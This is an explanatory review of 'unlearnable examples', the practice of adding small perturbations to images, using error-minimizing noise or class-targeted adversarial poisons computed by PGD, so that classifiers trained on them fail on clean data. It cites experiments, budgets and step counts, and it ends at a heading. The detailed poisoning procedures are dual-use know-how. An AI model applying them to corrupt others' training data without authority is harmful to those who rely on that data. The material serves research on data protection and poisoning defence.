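# Unlearnable examples: perturbing training data so that networks generalize poorly

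## What an unlearnable dataset is and who would make one

An unlearnable dataset is a set of training examples that look normal to people but are nearly useless for training a neural network. The owner adds a small perturbation to each example before releasing the data. A network trained on these examples fits them well but performs badly on ordinary ones. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name and gave the example of a selfie that still serves as a profile picture but is no good as training data. In its experiments on small colour photographs, a standard image classifier correctly identified about 95% of new pictures after training on clean images and about 20% after training on perturbed ones. Most research concerns images, but *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lists methods for text, audio, graphs and brain recordings.

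### How a network learns to classify images

An image classifier is a function f with many adjustable parameters θ. It takes an image x and gives a probability for each possible class. Training requires images with known labels and a score for how wrong the classifier is on each one. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss L, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

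Training repeats one operation many thousands of times. The program takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest) and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − α ∇θ L(f(x; θ), y)

The learning rate α sets the length of the step. By the end of training, the network labels nearly all of its training images correctly. This is weak evidence that it recognizes the objects in them, because it can reach a low loss using any pattern that correlates with the labels, including patterns unrelated to the objects. Researchers therefore hold back test images and report test accuracy, the share of these images that the network labels correctly. They measure how well unlearnable data works by clean test accuracy, which is the accuracy on unperturbed test images of a model trained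 on perturbed ones. Lower clean test accuracy means stronger protection.

Most published figures come from training one network, ResNet-18, on one dataset, CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, so random guessing scores 10%. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer network of a type introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which lets gradients pass back through many layers without fading. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) measured a test accuracy of 94.56% for a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take little compute because the images are so small. To check results on full-size images, researchers usually use ImageNet, which has over a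 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Two parties, and two names for what they do

The data owner perturbs the images once, before release, and cannot change them afterward. The owner also does not choose the network that someone else will train, its starting parameters or its training schedule. The collector sees only the perturbed images and has no clean originals to compare them with. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that the collector controls everything that happens to an image after release, from routine recompression to deliberate attempts to remove the perturbation. Because the owner cannot respond to any of this, success against a collector who takes no countermeasures is weak evidence of protection. Zhang and colleagues observe that claims of protection most often fail on this point.

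The people who might want such a dataset differ in how much of the data they control. A person posting photographs controls only their own. Huang and colleagues assume that this person has full access to their own portion of the training data and none to the rest, but their main experiments perturb the entire training set, which is a much easier case. A social media company can perturb every image that its users upload. Fowl and colleagues have this case in mind and give the company two motives, protecting users' privacy and keeping the competitive advantage of a large store of user data. Such a company receives its images one after another, so a method that needs the whole dataset at once does not suit it. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) describes an organization that agrees to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient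 to build a working model from it.

Legal remedies also exist, but they mostly come after the data has been used. Zhang and colleagues cite lawsuits by artists and Getty Images against the image-generation company Stability AI. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content and respect machine-readable copyright reservations.

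Different papers use opposite names for the same act. Fowl and colleagues call the person who perturbs the data the poisoner and the person who trains on it the victim, while Huang and colleagues call the perturbing side the defender. Shen, Zhu and Ma (2019) combine the two views in *TensorClog*, which presents a "poisoning attack" designed to protect privacy. The names conflict because the techniques come from security research on data poisoning, where the person training the model is the honest party and someone else tampers with the data. If the person training the model took the data without permission, the mathematics is the same, but sympathy shifts to the person who perturbed it. Li and colleagues accept that the label depends on the intentions of whoever uses the technique. Their survey uses "attack" to mean an attempt to make perturbed data learnable again, so the word can refer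 to either side. Zhang and colleagues call the owner the protector, a name that works whatever one thinks of the motive. The natural counterpart is the trainer, who collects the perturbed data and trains a model on it.

### Other ways of tampering with training data

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes availability violations from integrity violations. An availability violation stops a system from doing its normal work, for instance by raising its error rate, while an integrity violation lets something malicious through without disrupting normal operation. Making data unlearnable is an availability attack because it aims for low accuracy on everything.

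In a backdoor attack, by contrast, someone plants a trigger in the training data, and the trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carries a small yellow sticker. Huang and colleagues reject backdoors as a way to protect data because the model stays accurate on clean images, so the trainer still gets the model they wanted.

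Targeted poisoning is narrower still. The method in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) perturbs a small fraction of the training set so that the trained network misclassifies one chosen, unaltered test image. The network remains useful for other images, so this too would protect a dataset poorly.

### The perturbation budget

A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget ε of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Papers call this limit an ℓ∞ bound because it restricts the largest change to any single value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and all of them may change at once, each moving up or down independently. The perturbation can therefore contain a detailed pattern even though each change is small.

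The budget of 8 comes from research on fooling trained models, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Huang and colleagues adopted it on the ground that people cannot see changes of this size, and Fowl and colleagues used it too. Goldblum and colleagues complained that many poisoning methods allowed budgets large enough to corrupt the images visibly. Accuracy figures are comparable only if they were obtained with the same budget.

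The damage comes from choosing the direction of each change to an image, and the protector needs a network to compute that direction. The size of the changes alone does little harm. When Fowl and colleagues added random noise within 8/255 to the CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-18 still reached 90.52% accuracy, about four points below its clean result.

### Projected gradient descent

The protector does not know the trainer's network, so they use one of their own, a surrogate model, and hope that what works on it carries over. The standard tool for computing the perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Ordinary training holds the images fixed and changes the parameters. PGD holds the parameters fixed and changes the image:

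x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇x L(f(x(t); θ), y)) ]

The gradient now measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value. The sign function keeps only the gradient's sign, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount, α. The projection Π then clips any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to that limit. With α = 2 and ε = 8, a red value that starts at 120 and is pushed up at every step reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps when training their networks on CIFAR-10, and Fowl and colleagues use 250 to perturb a dataset. The fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker, takes a single step of size ε.

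PGD with a plus sign raises the loss until the surrogate gives the wrong label, which produces an adversarial example, while a minus sign lowers the loss and produces error-minimizing noise. To test how much the plus-sign result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around the same image. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. A protector with a million images to perturb can therefore expect one run per image to come close to the best result that a gradient method will find on that surrogate.

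Mądry and colleagues developed PGD for adversarial training, which perturbs the inputs anew at each step to raise the current model's loss and then trains the model on the perturbed inputs. This resembles training on an unlearnable dataset, but Fowl and colleagues point out that a released dataset's perturbations are fixed, so the network can fit them, whereas in adversarial training they keep changing and the network has to become insensitive to them.

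### What the protector would ideally compute

The protector wants perturbations δ that make the trained model as bad as possible on clean data. Fowl and colleagues write this as two problems, one inside the other:

choose δ to maximize the average of L(f(x; θ*(δ)), y) over clean examples (x, y),

where θ*(δ) is the θ that minimizes the sum of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training set,

with no value in any δᵢ larger than ε in either direction.

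In the inner problem, the trainer fits a network to the perturbed images. In the outer problem, the protector looks for the perturbations within the budget that give the fitted network the highest loss on clean images. For a deep network, a single improvement to δ would require running the whole training procedure and then differentiating back through every update. Simple models avoid this because one can solve their training problem exactly and differentiate the solution, but deep networks have no such solution. Every practical method therefore replaces the two-level problem with an easier one, and methods differ mainly in which easier problem they use.

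### Work before 2021

The exact method came first, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), which attacked a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary determined by a few of the training points. The optimal boundary shifts smoothly when one training point moves, so Biggio and colleagues could calculate the shift. They copied a training image, gave it the wrong label and altered it step by step to raise the error on held-out images. Adding one such image to 100 training images of two handwritten digits raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. This was still far from an unlearnable dataset, because the attacker inserted a mislabelled image and did not have to keep the change invisible.

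Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to make poisoning attacks on neural networks practical. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which is too slow for a network with millions of them. They replaced the full solution with a limited number of training steps and retraced those steps backwards, so they didn't have to store every intermediate state. On a spam filter trained on 100 emails, an attacker controlling 15% of the data could raise the error of a small neural network to 25%. The method still optimized one poisoned point at a time, and Fowl and colleagues describe it as ineffective against deep networks.

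In 2019 two groups began changing every training example slightly instead of changing a few by a lot. One of them, Shen and colleagues, developed TensorClog, which searches for perturbations that make the network's gradients very small, so that training stalls. They reported a 272% rise in test error on CIFAR-10. But if the error is small to begin with, it can grow several-fold and still leave a useful model. When Fowl and colleagues tested TensorClog at 8/255 on a ResNet-18, the error nearly tripled, but the network still classified 84.24% of clean images correctly. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the method works only if the trainer builds on a known, fixed feature extractor (the layers that turn an image into a compact description), and even then the effect is mild.

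Feng and colleagues stayed closer to the two-level problem with a method called DeepConfuse. They train a second network, a generator, that takes an image and produces a perturbation within the budget. In each of 500 rounds, they train a fresh surrogate classifier on the perturbed images and record its state at every step. Then, for each recorded state, they compute the result of one more update on perturbed images and adjust the generator to raise the updated classifier's loss on clean images. Each adjustment accounts for only one update of the classifier, whereas solving the two-level problem exactly would require accounting for the whole of training.

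On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.032 (just over 8/255), DeepConfuse cut the accuracy of a small network from 77.28% to 28.77%. Fowl and colleagues later measured 31.10% for a ResNet-18, so the effect was not limited to the original network. On photographs of two classes, a bird and a jellyfish, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though this required a budget of 0.1 and the results varied widely between runs. The method was also slow, taking five to seven days on a graphics processor even for simple datasets, according to Fowl and colleagues.

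Feng and colleagues also found that the trained networks had learned to classify images by their perturbations, which helps explain why the perturbations work. When given the perturbations alone, the networks still predicted the correct class in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Two 2021 papers applied PGD directly to a surrogate, without the generator or the recorded training runs. Huang and colleagues alternate between training the surrogate and adjusting the images to lower the surrogate's loss on the correct labels, which produces error-minimizing noise. Fowl and colleagues train a surrogate once on clean data, freeze it, and perturb each image until the surrogate misclassifies it. They then release the image with its original label as an adversarial poison. Neither method calculates how a perturbation will affect a fully trained model's clean accuracy, which is the objective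 in the two-level problem.

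## Making error-minimizing noise

Training changes a network's parameters only in response to loss, so an image whose loss is already near zero hardly affects them. Huang and colleagues built their method on this fact. The protector perturbs every image so that a surrogate model classifies it correctly with high confidence, hoping that a network trained on the perturbed images will have nothing left to learn.

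### The objective

The protector looks for

min over θ of the average over training examples (x, y) of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

with no value in any δ larger than ε in either direction.

Here f is the surrogate and θ its parameters. The inner minimization finds the perturbation within the budget that gives an image the lowest loss on its correct label. The outer minimization adjusts θ to lower the same loss further. Papers call this a min-min objective. Replacing the inner minimum with a maximum gives the objective for adversarial training.

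This formula leaves out the model's performance on clean images, which is part of the two-level problem the protector would ideally solve. Both of its levels minimize the same loss on perturbed images, so they amount to a single search over θ and δ together, and their order makes no difference. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reverses the order, with the perturbations in the outer level and the network in the inner one.

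Some solutions of this joint search don't protect the data. A large network can memorize its training set and reach a loss near zero on unperturbed images, so pairing that network with δ = 0 is about as good a solution as any other. Whether the noise harms generalization therefore depends on how the protector carries out the search.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe the true problem as a game in which the protector moves first and the trainer responds. They object that the min-min objective does not reflect the effect on clean test data. When they added a small share of error-minimizing images to a clean training set, a ResNet-18 lost only 0.19 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, though this is a hard test for error-minimizing noise because the trainer keeps all the clean images. Their own method, which calculates how the trained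 parameters respond to changes in the data, lowered accuracy by 5.54 points but took 162 hours to run instead of 8.4.

The simpler objective seems to sacrifice little effectiveness when the protector perturbs every image. In *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) tackled the two-level problem more directly, approximating the trainer's response with ten training steps at a time. A ResNet-18 trained on their perturbed CIFAR-10 reached 13.25% clean test accuracy, compared with 10.16% for error-minimizing noise in the same experiment.

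### The loop

The search alternates between the surrogate and the perturbations:

1. Train the surrogate for M steps, each on one batch of images with their current perturbations added.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed. For every image in the dataset, take T steps of PGD with the minus sign, which lowers the loss. Each step has size α and ends with clipping to the budget. Keep the resulting perturbation for the next round.
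3. Measure the surrogate's error on all the perturbed training images. Stop if it is below a threshold λ. Otherwise, return to step 1.

M sets how many training steps the surrogate takes before each update to the noise. Huang and colleagues used 10 steps for CIFAR-10, 20 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for a subset of ImageNet. At a common batch size of 128, 10 steps cover 1,280 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, or less than 3%.

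T and α together determine how far a perturbation can move in one round. Huang and colleagues set T to 20 and α to a tenth of the budget, which is 0.8 on the 0–255 scale. A colour value then needs ten steps to move from its original to the edge of the budget and twenty to move from one edge to the other, so a single round can completely reverse what earlier rounds did. Nearly all the computing goes into the noise, which takes 20 gradient computations per image, or a million per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,280 for training the surrogate.

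The threshold λ is 0.01, so the loop ends when the surrogate labels more than 99% of the perturbed training images correctly. These values are for sample-wise noise, which gives each image its own perturbation, and class-wise noise uses different values.

Error-minimizing noise can also be made without PGD. Huang and colleagues tried replacing the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, minimizing ‖δ‖² + L(f(x + δ; θ), y) for each image. This version took 200 steps on the noise for every 100 on the surrogate and worked slightly less well than PGD. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists nine later methods that modify the min-min objective or pursue similar objectives, including several designed to remain effective under adversarial training.

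### Why the surrogate gets so little training

Huang and colleagues say only that the surrogate should take fewer steps than in ordinary training for the noise to be effective. The reason may be that the minimization also has solutions that protect nothing. If the surrogate trains for a long time before the first noise update, it learns to recognize the objects, and its error can fall below the threshold with little help from the perturbations. PGD still produces full-size perturbations, because the sign function discards the size of the gradient, but they mostly strengthen features that the surrogate already uses to tell real objects apart. A network trained on such images learns to rely on those features, which still work to some extent on clean images.

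After only ten training steps, the surrogate is probably little better than guessing, and its gradients depend heavily on its arbitrary starting parameters. PGD adds to the images of each class whatever pattern the surrogate associates with that label. In the next round, this pattern predicts the label more reliably than the objects do, so the surrogate learns to rely on it, and PGD then strengthens it. The surrogate ends up labelling the images by a pattern that clean images lack.

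An experiment by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, fits this explanation. They perturbed each image to lower the loss of a fixed network already trained on clean data. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images still reached 61.35% clean test accuracy, compared with 94.62% after clean training. Huang and colleagues got about 20% with the same budget and the same type of trained network. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the gap of about 40 points can't be attributed to alternation alone.

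Tao and colleagues also analyse a simple two-class model in which each input contains one strong cue and many weak ones. Noise that strengthens the weak cues makes the best classifier rely on them too much, which lowers its accuracy on clean data. Noise that reverses the weak cues lowers that accuracy further.

It is less clear how short the training must be. The version with a size penalty trained the surrogate for 100 steps per round on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of a pass through the data, and its noise was still very effective.

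### A linear example

A two-class linear classifier shows how such small changes can remove nearly all of the loss. Its score is s = w · x + b, where x holds the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image on a scale from 0 to 1. The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier is right when s has the same sign as y. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). Suppose every weight is 0.05 or −0.05.

The best perturbation moves every input by the full budget in the direction that favours the correct label:

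δᵢ = ε · y · sign(wᵢ)

Each input then moves the score by 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.0016. That is negligible on its own, but all 3,072 contributions have the same sign:

change in ys = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8

An image exactly on the decision boundary has a score of 0, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The perturbation raises the probability to 0.992 and lowers the loss to about 0.008. Even an image that the classifier gets badly wrong, with ys = −3 and a loss of 3.05, ends up on the correct side of the boundary with a loss of 0.15.

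The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p) · y · (x + δ), where p is the probability of the correct label. For the image on the boundary, the noise reduces 1 − p from 0.5 to 0.008, which shrinks the gradient to about a sixtieth of its former size. A training step on this image then barely changes the weights, so the classifier learns almost nothing from it.

Random noise of the same size has no such effect. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 0.09. The loss on the boundary image stays between roughly 0.65 and 0.74.

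### What a new network learns from the noise

The calculation holds for the classifier whose weights the protector used, but the trainer starts with different weights. Suppose the trainer's linear classifier has weights of the same size with unrelated signs. The perturbation then works no better on it than random noise, so at the start of training the loss on a boundary image stays near 0.69 and the gradient keeps almost its full size, which leaves the classifier plenty to learn.

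The same formula gives the new classifier's gradient, −(1 − p) · (yx + yδ). For the perturbation above, yδ = ε · sign(w), where w holds the surrogate's weights, so this term is the same for every image in both classes. The image terms yx vary between examples and partly cancel, while the noise terms all push the weights in the same direction. Training therefore builds up weights that respond to the noise, and as they grow, the loss and the gradient shrink.

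Deep networks behave in a broadly similar way. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise added. During training, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients from perturbed images and those from the clean originals, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Before training it was 0.65, so the first steps on perturbed images also helped with clean ones. It fell to −0.12 in the first epoch (a full pass through the training data), rose to 0.23 in the third, and stayed within 0.002 of zero from the eighth to the tenth. By then, steps on perturbed images neither helped nor hurt the network on clean ones.

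Liu, Chen and Zhang also tested the trained network on its own training images without the added noise, and it labelled only 23.87% of them correctly. When they moved the perturbations to other images, the network still tended to predict the class that each perturbation came from, much as Feng and colleagues had found with DeepConfuse.

This result complicates the explanation that Huang and colleagues gave. They attributed the effect of class-wise noise to its correlation with the labels. They argued that sample-wise noise has no such explicit correlation and works because networks ignore examples with a low loss. But perturbations computed separately can still share a pattern. In the linear example, the protector computes δ for each image individually and gets the same perturbation for every image in a class.

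Networks learn something useful before they come to rely on the noise. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) tracked training on several kinds of perturbed data. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while clean test accuracy either stayed low or rose slightly and then fell. They then cut the learning rate to 0.0001, which was too low for a ResNet-18 to fit clean CIFAR-10. The network still reached 100% training accuracy on the perturbed images, so the noise was much easier to fit than the objects. But at this lower rate, clean test accuracy peaked much higher before it dropped.

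How quickly a network learns the noise therefore matters. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of 25 kinds of perturbation. The sooner the training loss first fell below 0.5, the lower the peak clean test accuracy during training tended to be. When a network fits the noise early, little loss remains to make it learn to recognize the objects.

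### Results when every image carries noise

Huang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits; CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes; and the first 100 classes of ImageNet, which provided full-size images. To save computing, they used only a fifth of the ImageNet training images for the sample-wise tests. They generated all the noise with a ResNet-18 surrogate.

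They then trained four networks from scratch on the perturbed images for 30 to 100 epochs, depending on the dataset, using standard random shifts, crops, flips and rotations. The networks were ResNet-18; the deeper ResNet-50; VGG-11, an older design with its layers in a simple sequence; and DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier ones. The table gives percent accuracy on clean test images after training on clean images and after training on images with sample-wise noise.

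| Dataset | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.38 → 35.91 | 96.02 → 8.22 | 95.97 → 7.66 | 96.37 → 10.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.27 → 29.00 | 94.77 → 19.93 | 94.42 → 18.89 | 95.04 → 20.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.67 → 17.71 | 70.96 → 14.81 | 71.32 → 12.19 | 74.15 → 13.71 |
| ImageNet subset | 48.66 → 11.38 | 60.42 → 12.20 | 61.58 → 11.12 | 63.76 → 15.44 |

Accuracy fell steeply in all sixteen cases, and the noise worked about as well on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as on the surrogate's own architecture. VGG-11 kept the most accuracy on three of the four datasets. On SVHN, the other three networks ended up close to the 10% expected from guessing. On the two datasets with 100 classes, guessing would score 1%, so networks with accuracies of 11% to 18% still learned something about the objects. The ImageNet figures are not directly comparable with the rest, because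 the paper's appendix lists a noise limit of 16/255 for ImageNet, twice that of the other datasets.

Later tests have reproduced the CIFAR-10 result, though the figure varies. Liu, Chen and Zhang ran the official code and trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. Its accuracy was 24.82% with random flips and crops (91.45% when trained on clean data) and 21.43% without them (83.93% on clean data). Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also used the original code and measured 32.83% at the end of training, with a peak of 33.77%, so stopping early would have gained less than one percentage point.

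Liu, Wang and Gao's 10.16% is the outlier in the other direction, and they may have tested a different form of the noise. Their CIFAR-100 result of 1.90% is much closer to the 3.95% that Huang and colleagues got with class-wise noise than to the 14.81% from sample-wise noise.

The original 19.93% is the sample-wise result most favourable to the protector. The reruns used different training schedules, and the noise itself can differ between runs, so a protector who repeats the procedure should expect accuracy between 20% and 33%. Even at 33%, the classifier is of little use because it gets two thirds of images wrong.

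### What the protector needs and how a run goes wrong

The protector needs a label for every image because PGD lowers the loss on a particular label. The noise then becomes a cue for that label, so the protector must anticipate how the trainer will divide the images into classes.

The protector also needs all the data at once, because the surrogate trains on the whole collection and every round updates every perturbation. According to Liu, Wang and Gao, the protector has to repeat the process for the entire dataset when new images arrive. They instead train a generator, which can perturb each new image in a single pass. When they trained it on only 60% of CIFAR-10 and used it to perturb the whole training set, clean test accuracy was still only about 20%.

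Making the noise for a small dataset takes a moderate amount of computation, which Huang and colleagues estimate at about 60% of a normal training run for CIFAR-10. Storage grows with the number and size of the images. Their official code keeps the CIFAR-10 noise in an array of 50,000 × 3 × 32 × 32 values, one perturbation per image, which takes about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Noise for a million photographs at 224 × 224 pixels would take about 600 gigabytes.

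Several mistakes can ruin a run, and some are hard to notice. If the protector trains the surrogate for too long in each round, the loop may end normally with noise that protects poorly. If PGD has a plus sign where it needs a minus, the loop turns into adversarial training, and the surrogate's error is unlikely to fall to 1%. If T × α is smaller than the budget, a perturbation needs more than one round to reach the limit.

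Mistakes can also happen after the loop has finished. The array matches perturbations to images only by position. If a later step reorders the images, each one receives another image's noise, often from a different class, and the noise no longer predicts the label. Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving a perturbed image rounds the noise and cuts off any pixel value outside this range.

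The stopping threshold detects none of these later errors. Meeting it also doesn't show that the noise works, because the surrogate can have a low error on perturbed images while the trainer's network still reaches high accuracy on clean test images. To check the noise, the protector has to load the saved files, train a new network on them from scratch and test it on clean images that weren't used to make the noise. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) points out that existing methods work only when the entire training set is perturbed, so even a good result holds only for a trainer who has no other data.

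## Using adversarial examples as poisons

Error-minimizing noise makes an image easier for the surrogate to classify, while the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues make it harder. With these poisons, the protector trains the surrogate only once, instead of alternating between training it and adjusting the noise as error-minimizing noise requires.

There was reason to doubt that adversarial examples would protect data, because they exploit the weaknesses of an already trained network, whereas the trainer's network starts from scratch and learns from the correct labels. Huang and colleagues had tried sample-wise adversarial noise and found that networks trained on it still did well on clean images. Fowl and colleagues used a much longer attack and reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%, compared with 19.93% for error-minimizing noise.

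### The procedure

1. Train a surrogate on the clean images with their correct labels.
2. Freeze its parameters.
3. For every image, take 250 steps of PGD, clipping to the budget after each one. At each step, apply a random augmentation, such as a shift or a flip, before passing the image to the surrogate.
4. Add the finished perturbation to the original image and release it with its original label.

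Step 3 includes augmentation because the trainer is likely to crop or flip the images, and a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions may then stop working. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which shares several authors with the poisoning paper, describes the technique. Each step draws a new random augmentation and computes the gradient through it, back to the pixels of the unaugmented image. This gradient is simple because each pixel of a shifted image is a weighted average of nearby original pixels.

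Fowl and colleagues use two objectives. In both, θₛ stands for the surrogate's frozen parameters, and no value in δ may exceed ε in either direction. The untargeted version raises the loss on the true label y:

choose δ to maximize L(f(x + δ; θₛ), y)

The class-targeted version lowers the loss on a particular wrong label:

choose δ to minimize L(f(x + δ; θₛ), g(y))

The function g assigns every class a wrong class and never assigns the same one twice. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) numbers the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 0 to 9 and shifts each by five places, so airplanes move toward "dog", cats toward "ship" and dogs toward "airplane".

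The PGD update uses a plus sign for the untargeted version and a minus sign for the class-targeted one. The class-targeted update is therefore the same as the one for error-minimizing noise, except that it uses a wrong label and a surrogate that already recognizes the objects.

The procedure is slow. According to Chen and colleagues, the original settings train the surrogate for 40 epochs and run the 250 steps eight times for each image. That makes 2,000 gradient computations per image, or 100 million for CIFAR-10. Liu, Chen and Zhang found that perturbing that dataset took about 11 hours. But once the surrogate is trained, the protector can perturb each image independently, which suits a company that receives images one at a time.

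### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The 6.25% accuracy is for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed within a budget of 8/255. Fowl and colleagues list it for the untargeted version, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later attributed it to the class-targeted one. Fowl and colleagues also say in their appendix that the untargeted figures come from one of the better sets of poisons, so an average set would probably protect the data somewhat less.

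Later measurements of accuracy are higher than 6%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made their own class-targeted poisons with the published code and got 8.15% at the end of training. Liu, Chen and Zhang got 19.11% when they trained with random flips and crops, and 35.90% without them. The higher figure without augmentation is surprising, since augmentation usually weakens a perturbation. A protector who repeats the procedure may not get accuracy as low as 6%, but even 36% is far below the 84% that the network reaches after the same training on clean images.

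On the full ImageNet, the choice of objective matters much more. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted poisons left 36.63% clean test accuracy, while class-targeted ones left only 1.45%. With the budget halved to 4/255, class-targeted poisons still held accuracy to 3.57%.

They explain the difference by noting that an untargeted attack can move an image toward any wrong class, and on ImageNet the surrogate assigns many of the resulting images to a few classes. If images from 50 true classes all acquire features of the same wrong class, those features appear with 50 different labels. The trainer's network can't determine the correct label from them, so it still has to learn features of the objects themselves. A permutation prevents this by giving each true class its own wrong class, whose features then predict a single label. The protector therefore has good reason to use class-targeted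 poisons for a dataset with many classes.

### How accuracy can fall below chance

A network that learned nothing about the objects would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test images, random guesses would typically land within 0.3 points of that figure, so 6.25% is too low to be chance. To score below chance, a network has to learn something about the classes and connect it to the wrong labels.

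Fowl and colleagues first checked that training had worked, and found that the network fitted the perturbed images almost perfectly. When they tested it on the clean versions of the same images, it misclassified most of them. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on the images it trained on and badly on new ones. This network failed on its own training images once the perturbations were removed, so it must have relied on the perturbations to fit them.

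The network also tended to confuse the same classes that the surrogate had confused on the poisons. Suppose the protector gives airplane images the features that the surrogate associates with dogs. The trainer's network learns to associate these features with the label "airplane". A clean photograph of a dog has the same features, so the network classifies it as an airplane.

Chen and colleagues saw this pattern with their own poisons. Their networks tended to assign a clean image to the class five places away. With this shift, airplanes and dogs are each other's targets, so the surrogate and the trained network confuse the same pairs of classes. The networks also favoured one class regardless of the image, and that class could change during training, so swapped features do not explain every error.

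The most direct evidence comes from changing only the labels. Fowl and colleagues took the poisons, replaced each correct label with the surrogate's wrong prediction, and trained a new network. Its accuracy on clean test images was 75.69% when the labels were the surrogate's full list of class probabilities, and 78.98% when they were just the predicted class. The network reached this accuracy even though the new labels look wrong to a person, with airplanes labelled "dog", for example. Since the images hadn't changed, the perturbations must contain features that are useful for recognizing real objects. With the original labels, those same features mislead the network.

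A trainer could not easily use this experiment's method to recover the data, because the trainer has neither the surrogate nor its predictions. Even with labels that match their features, training on the poisons gives accuracy about 16 points below the 94.56% from clean training.

### A linear example of reversed features

The two-class linear classifier from the discussion of error-minimizing noise illustrates the reversal numerically. All its weights are 0.05 or −0.05, and the full budget changes its score by about 4.8. We omit the constant term b for simplicity. Suppose this classifier is the surrogate and has learned from clean data to separate the classes. It gives one image a score of 3 in favour of the correct label, or a probability of 0.95.

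The adversarial perturbation moves every input against the correct label:

δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ)

The score in favour of the correct label falls from 3 to −1.8, so the surrogate gets the image wrong. A second classifier, with the sign of every weight reversed, gives the perturbed image a score of 1.8 in favour of the correct label, a probability of 0.86, so it fits the training data. On the clean image, its score is −3, and the probability of the correct label is only 0.05. It is wrong on every clean image that the surrogate gets right.

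Training on the perturbed images favours the second classifier. The noise contributes −ε · sign(w) to the weight update for every image in both classes, which pushes the new weights away from the surrogate's. The original images push the new weights toward the surrogate's, but the noise has a stronger effect for any image with an original score below 4.8.

The pattern in error-minimizing noise, by contrast, probably has little to do with real differences between the classes. Learning it doesn't help a network classify clean images, so the network's accuracy on them ends up near chance rather than below it.

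The reversal lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Whether this protects the data better than chance-level accuracy depends on what the trainer can do with a model that is wrong in a predictable way. On ImageNet, the 1.45% accuracy is low but still above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

### Why 20 steps failed and 250 worked

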